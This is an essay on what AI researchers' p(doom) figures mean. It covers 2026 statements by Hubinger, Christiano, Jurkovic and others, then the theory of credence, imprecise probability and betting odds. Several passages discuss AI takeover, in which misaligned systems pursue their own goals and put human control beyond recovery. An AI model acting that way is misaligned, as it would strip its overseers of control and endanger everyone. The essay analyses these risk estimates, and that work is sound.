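# What individual AI researchers' risk probabilities mean and how they should be reported

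## What numbers are researchers giving, and what is each one about?

A personal AI risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability someone gives that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster. The disaster may be human extinction, the loss of human control over powerful AI systems, or something narrower, such as a pandemic engineered with an AI's help. Researchers have given such figures in interviews, posts and surveys for years, mostly as percentages. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on this scale, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and each figure is one person's judgment.

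Most people outside the field first heard of these figures in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), replied the same night. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

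Many people took this as a warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Others saw it as fear marketing, a way to advertise the power of Anthropic's product weeks before a share offering that could value the company at 2 trillion dollars. Coxon had tried to preempt that accusation in his thread, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested.

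Neither camp said much about what the 10% was a probability of. Coxon's claim covered the period to the end of the decade, about four years away, and he gave no probability for it. Hubinger endorsed that claim and in the next sentence gave a probability for a different claim, about the next ten years. Someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 12% might put extinction by 2030 at 2% or 11%, and Hubinger's post is consistent with either.

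### Terms

A probability is a number from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen), so a 10% chance is 0.1. A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, measured on the same scale. Their stated probability is the number or phrase they give publicly, which may not match their credence.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Mathematicians write it P(A | B) and read it "the probability of A given B". For example, the probability that a driver dies in a crash given that the driver wears no seat belt can be high even if nearly everyone wears a belt and few drivers die.

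A survey can report the mean of its answers (their sum divided by their number) or the median (the middle answer when they are sorted). Five answers of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72% have a median of 5% and a mean of 20%, so a few very worried people can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. Surveys of AI researchers mostly report medians, but these still vary with the wording of the question. Some studies also ask superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions.

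The term p(doom) borrows the textbook notation P(A), the probability of an event A, and replaces A with "doom". It seems to have begun as an inside joke among people who argued about AI risk online, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That origin is part of the problem, because nobody had to define "doom" for a joke. Axios calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from criminals with AI-designed weapons to AI systems that escape human control.

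To give a risk probability that other people can use, a speaker has to specify an outcome (what happens), a horizon (by when) and a condition (on what assumptions). If the speaker leaves one out, listeners have to guess it and may guess differently.

### Ten statements by eight people

The best-documented statements come from the speakers' own posts or from transcripts. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a long post that Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote in November 2026. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, published an open letter to his family on Thanksgiving. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its central sentence. Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings and joined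 OpenAI's board in September. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length from a public lecture he gave in Toronto on 9 November. A week later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for a figure in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much to develop neural networks, has given several figures over the years. The table shows the one that *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes with both an outcome and a date.

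The wording for the other three speakers is mostly a reporter's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his figure to Axios in 2025. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recorded a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, and a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, paraphrases it. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, spoke at an October summit that EconoTimes covered in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Quotation marks in the table enclose the speaker's own words, and the rest is paraphrase.

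| Who, when | Number or phrase | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Sept 2026 | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | none given | Zeteo |
| Hinton, in or before 2025 | "a 10% chance" | AI will "wipe out humanity" | "in the next 20 years" | none given | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | none given | Axios |
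| Nanda, Sept 2026 | at least 10% | AI could lead to human extinction | none given | none given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Turner, Oct 2026 | one in three | AI kills humanity | ten years | "It depends on what we do next" | EconoTimes |
| Jurkovic, Nov 2026 | "similar to that of a coin toss" | humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" | "before the end of 2030" | no "substantial deliberate slowdown" | Faisal |
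| Shlegeris, Nov 2026 | "maybe 20%" | misaligned AI stops people "going about life normally": death, enslavement, or collateral damage such as a major war | "within a year" | none given | Wennerberg |
| Christiano, 9 Nov 2026 | "a high risk" | AI takeover | "within the next 3 years" | none given | Wells |
| Christiano, same lecture | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | development goes as fast as possible | Wells |
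| Christiano, 16 Nov 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | "over the next year" | none given; "significantly more" if developers go full speed | Patel |

Even a direct quotation can be attributed to the wrong person. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes the "maybe 20 percent" sentence to Christiano, but five days earlier Wennerberg had quoted it from Shlegeris's post. This looks like a plain misattribution. It gives Christiano twice the one-year figure he gave Patel, and for a much broader outcome.

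### What changes when the outcome changes

Amodei's phrase, "really, really badly", is the vaguest in the table. It covers a world under permanent dictatorship, and perhaps one with mass unemployment and a few lost wars. An August article in Fortune (2026) repeated his 25% and explained "the future" in brackets as "our existence", which turns a broad worry into something close to an extinction estimate. Amodei may have meant that, but his words don't make it clear.

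Christiano defined his terms more carefully. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He told the Toronto audience that many people were reasonably likely to die during or soon after a takeover, and that it would end human self-determination even if they survived. His probability of takeover must therefore be at least as high as his probability of extinction by takeover, and could be much higher. His 10% and Nanda's 10% are probabilities of different events.

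Turner has given the same figure for AI takeover and human extinction. In a September essay for The Guardian, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, with no timeframe in that passage. In October he gave one in three for AI killing humanity within ten years, as EconoTimes noted. If both figures were exact, they would imply that any AI takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone, leaving aside deaths that people might cause with AI. More likely, "one in three" is his rough figure for something very bad and far from certain. He reportedly called it an intuitive judgment from experience rather than the output of a formal model, and such a judgment is probably too imprecise to capture a difference of a few percentage points between the two outcomes.

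### What changes when the horizon changes

Reports of Hinton's 10% estimate rarely agree on the time period. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving 10% within twenty years. Faisal reports 10% within a decade, Fortune 10% to 20% within three decades, and Axios 10% to 20% with no date. According to Zeteo, he said on the BBC in September that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Giving 10% for both ten and twenty years would imply that the second decade adds no risk, which Hinton is unlikely to believe. Either he rounds heavily or some reports have the time period wrong. In April 2024 he gave a much higher figure, putting the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%, though an existential threat need not mean extinction.

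Hinton and Hubinger appear to cite the same number, but they disagree if we take their rows at face value and ignore the gap between the dates on which they spoke. Hinton puts extinction within twenty years at 10%. Hubinger puts it above 10% within ten years, so he must also put it above 10% within twenty, since whatever happens within ten years also happens within twenty. We can't tell how far apart they are, because Hubinger gave only a floor, and ">10%" is consistent with both 11% and 60%.

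The one-year figures are further away than they look. Suppose, for the sake of a common scale, that every year carries the same risk *h* for a world that has survived so far. The risk over *n* years is then

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

On that assumption, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk every year comes to 65% over ten. Christiano wouldn't accept the assumption, since he has said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, and he might also think that the danger falls once somebody solves the technical problem. Still, the calculation shows roughly how much two people's estimates can differ when both say "10%".

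His wording for the one-year risk was also less exact than the headlines suggested. He called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which only chooses between two orders of magnitude. Someone who put the risk at 5% could honestly say the same. Constantin (2026) quotes the phrase correctly, but the title, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turns it into a point estimate.

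### What changes when the condition changes

Jurkovic's coin toss holds only if nobody slows AI development down. To get from there to his overall probability of disaster by 2030, one needs two more numbers: the chance of a slowdown, and the risk that remains if it comes. With D for disaster and S for slowdown,

$$P(D) = P(D \mid \text{no } S)\,P(\text{no } S) + P(D \mid S)\,P(S).$$

If the risk is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one (the 10% is only an illustration), the overall risk depends on how likely a slowdown is. It is 30% if a slowdown has a 50% chance and 18% if it has an 80% chance. A reader could therefore accept Jurkovic's sentence and still hold an unconditional figure below Turner's.

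Christiano's coin-flip estimate also has a condition, and it is a harsher one. He gave the estimate for a bad case in which developers build as quickly as they can. Wilkins opened his article by suggesting that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get", and gave the period as "the next year or so", while Wells gives three years. The quotation further down the article includes the condition, but a reader who stopped at the first paragraph would have thought the coin toss was the good case.

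If a speaker gives no condition, the natural reading is that the number is an average over everything companies and governments might do, including in response to the warning. Christiano's figure for the coming year seems to be such an average, since he immediately added that it would be significantly higher if developers pressed on without precautions. Hubinger's might be an average, or it might assume that the industry carries on as it is. Turner's remark that it depends on what we do next is consistent with either reading.

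People whose headline figures are far apart may agree when they answer the same question. Jurkovic is known for 50% and Shlegeris for 20%. But in the letter, Jurkovic also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, because an AI has taken over or because everyday life has been badly disrupted. That is close to the outcome Shlegeris described, over a similar period, and the top of Jurkovic's range matches Shlegeris's 20%. Turner's one in three is also compatible with Hubinger's ">10%".

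### Statements without a number

Several insiders who joined in that September gave no percentage. Jason Wolfe, of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", in a post where he called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two months later he spoke of a "high risk" within three years, though he said at the lecture that it was hard to put a figure on "high". His estimate may have risen, or he may just have been talking about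 a longer period, and the two phrases don't show which.

### Three readings of the number

Even when a researcher specifies the outcome, horizon and condition, the number can mean different things. It may be a report of belief. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and on this reading his figure describes what he believes, however he arrived at it. It may instead represent betting odds, the terms on which the speaker would stake something they value. Drake Thomas, a colleague of Hubinger's, came close to this when he wrote that he would burn his equity to the ground "for a 1% higher chance we make it out of this situation alive". Or the number may be a signal that the speaker chooses for its effect on listeners, whether to frighten a government into acting or, as the cynics had it in September, to sell shares.

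## Does "10%" describe a degree of belief?

Probabilities can describe things other than beliefs, so Hubinger's figure may not be a report of what he believes, though that is the natural reading. "There is a 10% chance of rain" could be a claim about how often it rains on days like this one, about the state of the atmosphere, about how strongly the weather data support rain, or about how confident the forecaster is. Which of these the speaker means determines whether the speaker can be mistaken and what a listener who disagrees is disputing. A rounded version of Hubinger's claim can serve as a test case: there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2036.

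### Four meanings of "10%"

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), treats Graunt's figure as the model of a good probability because anyone could repeat the sums. His figure is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. The next ten years will happen only once, so the frequency of extinction by 2036 will be either 0 or 1, and "10%" would be wrong either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) makes the same argument about a coin tossed only once, which lands heads either 0% or 100% of the time, however fair it is.

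A frequentist can try to find more cases by imagining the decade running repeatedly and asking how often it would end in extinction. But somebody has to decide what stays the same in each run, such as the companies, the elections or what researchers discover, and nobody will ever observe a rerun. A frequentist could also place the decade in a larger group of past events, its reference class. The Cosmos essay suggests new technologies that went wrong, catastrophes that struck whole species, and unprecedented transitions in intelligence. These classes give different numbers, and frequencies can't be used to choose between them. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that on his theory even one person's probability of dying has no meaning. So if Hubinger's sentence has a meaning, it isn't about a frequency.

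Some probabilities seem to be properties of physical things. A radium atom has about a 50% chance of decaying within 1,600 years whatever anyone thinks, and on the propensity view that chance is a real tendency of the atom or its surroundings. The world of 2026 may also have some physical tendency to contain no humans by 2036. But a person can have a 10% credence in extinction and be sure that the physical chance is not 10%. *Expressivist theories of chance and lawhood* (2006) makes the general point about belief and chance. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. The physical chance of heads is 0 or 1, but 50% is still a sensible credence. AI could be like that coin. If today's training methods reliably lead to systems that would seize control, or reliably don't, the chance of a takeover may already be near 1 or near 0, and the 10% measures our ignorance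 of which.

"10%" could also describe how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Detectives can ask how strongly the evidence implicates a suspect without asking how sure anyone feels, and everybody may irrationally believe a suspect is guilty when the evidence suggests otherwise. On this reading, Hubinger could be sincere and still wrong, because he has misjudged what the evidence supports. The right number also depends on whose evidence we mean. He works inside Anthropic and has presumably seen things that outsiders haven't, so 10% might be right on his evidence and 3% on theirs. The main difficulty is that nobody knows how to calculate the degree of support for a claim like this one. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, said that he couldn't perceive such relations between evidence and claims at all, and that other people disagreed about them.

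The remaining possibility is that "10%" describes the speaker's credence, or degree of belief. The Cosmos essay is right that every p(doom) is at least that, since no researcher can look up the answer in a table like Graunt's. A credence is a state of mind, but the researcher may still be trying to match the support that the evidence gives, just as someone guessing a stranger's age is trying to get the real age right.

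### Can a credence be wrong?

Most philosophers who study credences are Bayesians of some kind. They hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 must give 90% to survival until then, and can't give 15% to extinction by 2030. A person who learns evidence *E* should also replace their credence in a claim *X* with their earlier conditional probability P(X | E).

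James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave a reason to care about coherence that doesn't involve betting. If true claims have the value 1 and false claims 0, the error in someone's credences can be measured by adding up the squared differences from those values. A person who gives extinction 0.1 and survival 0.7 is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. Their error is 0.10 if humanity survives and 1.30 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.2 and 0.8 would give errors of 0.08 and 1.28. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in either case, so anyone can show before 2036 that the incoherent person has made a mistake.

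Two researchers can both have coherent credences and still disagree widely, though. Suppose they read the same safety report and have no other relevant evidence. Both think its findings are twice as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't, so by Bayes' theorem both should double their odds. The researcher who started at 2% (odds of 1 to 49) ends up at about 4%. The researcher who started at 30% (3 to 7) ends up at about 46%. They are now further apart, at least in percentage points, and the whole gap comes from their different starting credences, or priors.

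Subjective Bayesians who follow Bruno de Finetti see nothing wrong here. For them, a credence is defective only if it clashes with the person's other credences or the person failed to update it properly. These rules make it very hard to criticise anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they even allow someone to be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. Objective Bayesians add that evidence largely determines what a rational person may believe. On the most extreme version, the Uniqueness Thesis, only one credence is rational given any body of evidence, so at least one of our two researchers has gone wrong.

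Objective Bayesians need a way to choose priors, and the classic proposal is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how you list the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if you treat all side lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if you do the same with face areas, and 1/8 with volumes. With AI, listing the outcomes as "extinction" and "no extinction" gives extinction a probability of 50%, and splitting survival into "humans keep control" and "humans lose control" lowers it to a third. Nobody would defend either figure, but the example shows why strict uniqueness, the view that the evidence supports exactly one probability, is hardest to believe where evidence is scarce.

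A moderate view seems more plausible, on which the evidence rules out some credences and permits several others. Someone who put extinction by 2036 at one in a billion, or at 99.99%, would need a remarkable argument, and without one we could call the figure unreasonable. It is much less clear that the evidence is enough to choose between 3% and 15%. Two careful people might differ by that much without either making an error.

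### Reporting a belief or expressing one

Some accounts treat words like "probably" as descriptions of somebody's mind or evidence. Seth Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, calls these accounts descriptivist and argues that they fail. On such an account, a speaker who gives "10%" as a credence is talking about themselves. The Bayesian Richard Jeffrey held roughly this view, saying that a person who puts rain at 70% is reporting the odds at which they would bet on it.

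Disagreement is one problem for the view that "10%" describes the speaker's degree of belief. In an example Yalcin takes from the philosopher Huw Price, you say that it will probably snow and I disagree. I am not denying that snow is likely given *your* evidence, and I may agree that it is. Similarly, a critic who answers Hubinger with "no, it's under 1%" isn't accusing him of misreporting his degree of belief.

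The descriptivist could appeal to a larger body of evidence, such as everything anyone could in principle find out. That would give the two of them something to disagree about, but it would mean that ordinary speakers claim far more than they intend to. Price imagines a surgeon who tells a patient that the operation has probably been successful, and adds that painful and expensive tests would settle the matter. The surgeon knows that better evidence is available and makes no claim about what it would show. AI researchers are often in this position. They can give 10% today and readily admit that next year's experiments may lead them to a very different number.

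Yalcin's other argument is about grammar. We can easily follow the instruction "suppose that AI kills everyone by 2036 and I don't expect it to". But "suppose that AI kills everyone by 2036 and it probably won't" is nonsense, as is Yalcin's own example, "suppose it's raining and it probably isn't". If "it probably won't" were only a remark about the speaker's expectations, both instructions should make sense.

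Yalcin's alternative is a form of expressivism, on which believing that extinction is unlikely is simply having a low credence in extinction, with no further belief about one's own mind. His example is a dog, Fido, who stares at his owner during dinner. We can truly say that Fido thinks he might get a bone without supposing that Fido has any views about his own knowledge. Someone who says "10%" expresses a credence and puts it forward for others to share, just as someone who says "it's raining" expresses a belief but is talking about the weather.

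The philosopher Sarah Moss developed a related idea in the book *Probabilistic Knowledge*. As Easwaran (2018) explains in a review, Moss replaces the ordinary proposition, which is simply true or false of the world, with "probabilistic content" as the thing that people believe, assert and know. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a critical reading of the book, gives the formal version. The content of "the probability that P is 0.6" is the set of all probability functions μ that assign 0.6 to P. If *E* is extinction within ten years, then Hubinger's claim and the critic's have the contents

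$$\{\mu : \mu(E) > 0.1\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{\mu : \mu(E) < 0.01\}.$$

No function belongs to both sets, so nobody can coherently accept both claims. But "my credence is above 10%" and "my credence is below 1%" can both be true when different people say them. Moss also allows credences to be knowledge, so a 10% credence might be knowledge if somebody reached it by careful study, and might not be if they took it from a podcast.

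Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that credences are beliefs about evidential probability. If so, every argument about p(doom) is an argument about what the evidence supports. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, objects that a person's credence can differ from the probability they think the evidence supports. A researcher could be very confident of a catastrophe, and act accordingly, while admitting that the evidence for it is weak. We may think this researcher is irrational, but we can understand their state of mind, and we couldn't if confidence and judgments about evidence were the same thing. Schwarz seems to be right. A rational person's credence should perhaps match the evidence, but whether a given researcher's does is a separate question.

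"That's just your opinion" is a poor reply to Hubinger if it means that he has only described himself and there is nothing to argue about. His claim conflicts with the critic's, and each of them can offer reasons. Someone who says "It's raining" is also giving an opinion, and it can still be disputed. The Cosmos essay strengthens the complaint by arguing that if a probability doesn't have to correspond to anything in the world, it can't be wrong about the world and so carries no information about it. This works against an extreme subjectivist, but not against someone who thinks that credences should fit the evidence, who can define a mistake as giving a claim much more or less confidence than the evidence supports. The essay is more convincing when it says that no rule forces two coherent people to agree.

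The reply is also fair if the listener means "you haven't given me a reason to adopt your number". If a good weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, most of us adopt that credence without asking to see the data. Trusting AI researchers in the same way on extinction would require separate evidence of their judgment and track record. A listener who doesn't already trust the speaker will learn more by asking for the argument. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, which gives its author's own figure as about 80%, recommends using the number this way and says that "what do you believe" is mainly a good way to get to "why do you believe that".

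The argument over "10%" may not be settled even in 2036. Yalcin describes a gangster, Fat Tony, who plants convincing evidence of his own murder. On television, one expert says that Fat Tony is dead and another says that he *might* be dead. Fat Tony, watching at home, knows that the first expert is wrong. When asked whether the second expert is wrong too, people give different answers or shrug. If humanity is still around in 2036, many people will probably react the same way when asked whether "10%" was wrong.

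### The same number on thin evidence

John Maynard Keynes noticed in 1921 that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. He called the amount of relevant evidence the "weight" of an argument. New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase because "weight of evidence" often means something else, such as how far the evidence favours one side in a trial.

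Suppose you have two coins. You have tested the first thoroughly and know that it is fair. The second came from a magician's shop, and you think its long-run share of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 (a uniform prior). Your credence that the next toss lands heads is 50% for both coins.

Now each coin lands heads ten times in a row. For the fair coin you should still say 50%, since you already knew its bias and the run was luck. For the magician's coin, the run is much more likely if θ is high, and averaging over the possible values gives

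$$P(\text{heads next} \mid \text{ten heads}) = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta \cdot \theta^{10}\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{10}\, d\theta} = \frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12},$$

or about 92%. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, by which the probability of another success after *N* successes in a row is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

Your states of mind about the two coins were not quite the same, even though your credence in heads was 50% for both. Before the first toss, you would have given the fair coin a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten straight heads, and the magician's coin a 1 in 11 chance. A single figure for the next toss leaves out this difference in your other credences. Joyce similarly argues that the balance of any body of evidence is reflected in the credence itself, while its weight is reflected mainly in how stable the credence is as more evidence comes in.

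A researcher's 10% might come from years of work that has already taken account of most of the relevant arguments, or it might be a first guess that one good paper could move to 2% or 40%.

### A range, or a number with its resilience

Some philosophers think that no single number is right when the evidence is thin. The 11/12 depended on the uniform prior. Someone who began as though they had already seen the magician's coin land heads fifty times and tails fifty times would be at only about 54% after the run of ten. If nothing in the evidence favours one prior over the other, there seems to be no reason to pick one. Joyce and others therefore represent a person's state of belief by a set of credence functions, called an imprecise probability. Instead of 10%, a researcher's set might include every value from 2% to 20%. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is easy to read this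 way.

Roger White and Aron Vallinder pointed out that this proposal can leave you unable to learn, a problem that *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* examines. Suppose you know nothing about the coin and so include *every* prior in your set. Some of those priors favor tails so strongly that ten heads, or even ten thousand, barely change them. Your range for the next toss therefore stays at 0 to 1, as it was before the run. You can avoid this by excluding those priors, but you had no evidence against them, and the reason for using a set was to let only evidence shape belief.

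Ranges are harder to use when making decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 units and would remove a risk of losing 100. At 10%, the expected loss is 10, so the measure is worth buying. With a range of 2% to 20%, the expected loss is between 2 and 20, so the measure is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others. One could act on the highest figure, the lowest or the midpoint, but each of these rules bases the decision on a single number again.

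The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in which someone whose credence is a range can miss a guaranteed gain. You are offered a bet that wins $15 if it stays dry tomorrow and loses $10 if it rains, then another that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees you $5. Someone whose credence in rain ranges from 10% to 80% may reasonably decline both, since each bet has a negative expected value at some credence in that range. Anybody with a single credence will accept at least one, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should plan to take both. This reply handles the case but adds a rule about plans to the theory.

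Many forecasters prefer to give one number and then say how resilient it is, meaning how little they expect it to move. A forecaster might say, "12%, but if I spent another month on this I could easily end up at 5% or 25%." A decision-maker can use the number directly, and the rest conveys the weight of the evidence, which the number leaves out.

Resilience concerns how much a credence is likely to change. A coherent person can't expect their credence to rise on balance, or they should raise it now. Someone at 10% might be sure of staying between 9% and 11%, or might think it equally likely that a month's work will take them to 1% or to 19%. The expected future credence is 10% in both cases, but the second person has much more reason to do the month's work before making an expensive decision.

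Giving a figure as exact as 12% does no harm if the speaker is clear about how rough it is. If the speaker leaves that out, the usual objection that 12% sounds falsely precise has some force, because people tend to assume that anyone who says "12%" has done a calculation. Critics would prefer "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely", but rounding doesn't show how uncertain the speaker is. "10%" might mean exactly 10% or anything from 5% to 15%, a threefold range. In forecasting tournaments, rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% made them measurably less accurate. The same rounding made no detectable difference to other people's scores, so the extra two points in an AI researcher's 12% may contain very little information.

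### Own impressions and deference to peers

A stated credence can also leave unclear whether the researcher has adjusted for other people's views. A researcher might work through the arguments and conclude that extinction is 60% likely, which is their own impression. They might then remember that many equally informed colleagues say 5%, decide that they have probably missed something, and settle on 20%, which is their all-things-considered view. Both numbers are honest answers to "what's your p(doom)?", and speakers rarely say which they are giving.

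Deferring to peers is often sensible for an individual, but it causes problems when other people collect the answers and treat them as independent. Suppose four researchers speak in turn, and their own impressions are 20%, 2%, 2% and 2%. The first says 20%. Each of the others moves halfway from their own impression to the average of what they have heard so far, so the second says 11%, the third 8.75% and the fourth about 7.6%. The stated figures average almost 12%, nearly twice the 6.5% average of the impressions, because the first speaker's opinion has influenced every later answer. If one of the 2% researchers had spoken first, deference would have pulled the average below 6.5%.

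*In partial defence of p(doom)* lists such cascades among the meme's drawbacks, and raises the concern that people become less willing to hold unusual beliefs once they can see what everyone around them accepts. Someone who wants a single expert's best guess should ask for the all-things-considered view, but someone who plans to average many experts' estimates, or to learn what each has noticed that the others haven't, should ask for impressions. Hubinger's "I personally think" sounds like an impression, but people also say that after weighing up what their colleagues believe. If ten researchers at one company all say 10%, they may have reached that figure separately, or one of them may have reached it and the other nine deferred.

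## Can the number be read as betting odds?

One old way to find out what someone believes is to offer them a bet. Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs by their effects on action, and he thought betting was a basically sound, though limited, way to do it. De Finetti went further in *La prévision* (1937) and identified a person's credence with the price at which they would bet.

### The price of a ticket

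Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AI systems take over by 2036 and nothing if they don't. A researcher would pay up to $10 for it, and if she owned one she would sell it for $10 or more. On the betting account, this is what it means for her to have a 10% credence in a takeover. In general, a credence of *p* in an event is the price *p* at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The price matches the credence because the ticket's expected payoff is

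$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p.$$

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, compares measuring someone's beliefs to weighing iron. A lump of iron has no numbers inside it, but we can weigh it by balancing it against standard kilograms. Offering someone bets at different prices is supposed to measure the strength of their beliefs in the same way.

The account also gives a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. Suppose the researcher gives 10% to a takeover, 5% to a pandemic that people engineer with an AI's help, and 12% to one or the other happening. Assume that at most one of these can happen by 2036, and that either would leave enough of the economy standing to settle bets. A bookmaker can now sell her a takeover ticket for $10 and a pandemic ticket for $5, and buy from her a ticket that covers both events for $12. Each ticket pays $100 if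 an event it covers happens, so she thinks all three prices are fair.

| Her trade | Takeover | Pandemic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the takeover ticket for $10 | +$90 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Buys the pandemic ticket for $5 | −$5 | +$95 | −$5 |
| Sells the "either" ticket for $12 | −$88 | −$88 | +$12 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |

She loses $3 whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. If she had given 18% for "either", the bookmaker could have reversed every trade and taken the same $3, so only 15% protects her. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, which is roughly that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability.

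The danger of meeting a clever bookmaker is probably not the only thing wrong with 12%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, she can refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker who traded in the other direction would hand her a sure gain. Ramsey gives a better diagnosis, which is that her choices depend on how somebody describes the options to her. She values a takeover ticket and a pandemic ticket at $15 together but an "either" ticket at $12, even though the pair and the single ticket are worth the same in every outcome. When a researcher gives separate figures for several exclusive disasters, anyone can check for this mistake by adding them up, with no money involved.

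### Why a price can differ from a credence

What people will pay for a bet depends on more than their beliefs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone with £10,000 who faces a 5% chance of losing £9,000 and can pay £1,000 for full insurance. The expected loss is only £450, but buying can still be sensible, because losing nearly everything hurts far more than losing the premium. Reading £1,000 for a £9,000 payout as betting odds would give the buyer a credence of 11%, more than double the 5% they actually believe.

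De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, so that a loss would hardly matter. But Ramsey had already seen that people may not bother to think about such small bets. A busy researcher, for example, might agree to a $5 bet at almost any odds to end the conversation.

People can also bet strategically. Someone who wants others to take AI risk seriously may accept terrible odds in public because they value the attention more than the money. A bet can also change the belief it was supposed to measure. If you bet heavily that you will sleep well tonight, you may lie awake worrying about the money. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* argues that this problem is fundamental, since your credence in a claim can differ from your credence that the claim would be true if you bet on it. Most AI researchers have too little influence over the outcome for this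 to matter much, but it could matter for the head of a company who bet a fortune that there would be no AI takeover.

One reply is to define credence as the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not they would trade at it. This avoids most of these problems but gives up the main attraction of betting, because we would have to ask the researcher what price she regards as fair and trust her answer, just as we already have to trust her "10%".

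Betting odds are still informative for ordinary questions about AI. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus, bet on whether there would be a crash by the end of 2026, defined by revenue thresholds for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash against Marcus's $25,000, and so breaks even if the probability of a crash is 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%.

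A larger bet followed in August 2026, when the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The break-even probability is 20%, so the bet suggests that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below. It doesn't show how far above or below, so MacAskill might be at 25% or 80%. He might need to be well above 20% to find the bet attractive, since he would be collecting in a much richer world, where an extra dollar would probably mean less to him.

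### Why extinction breaks the account

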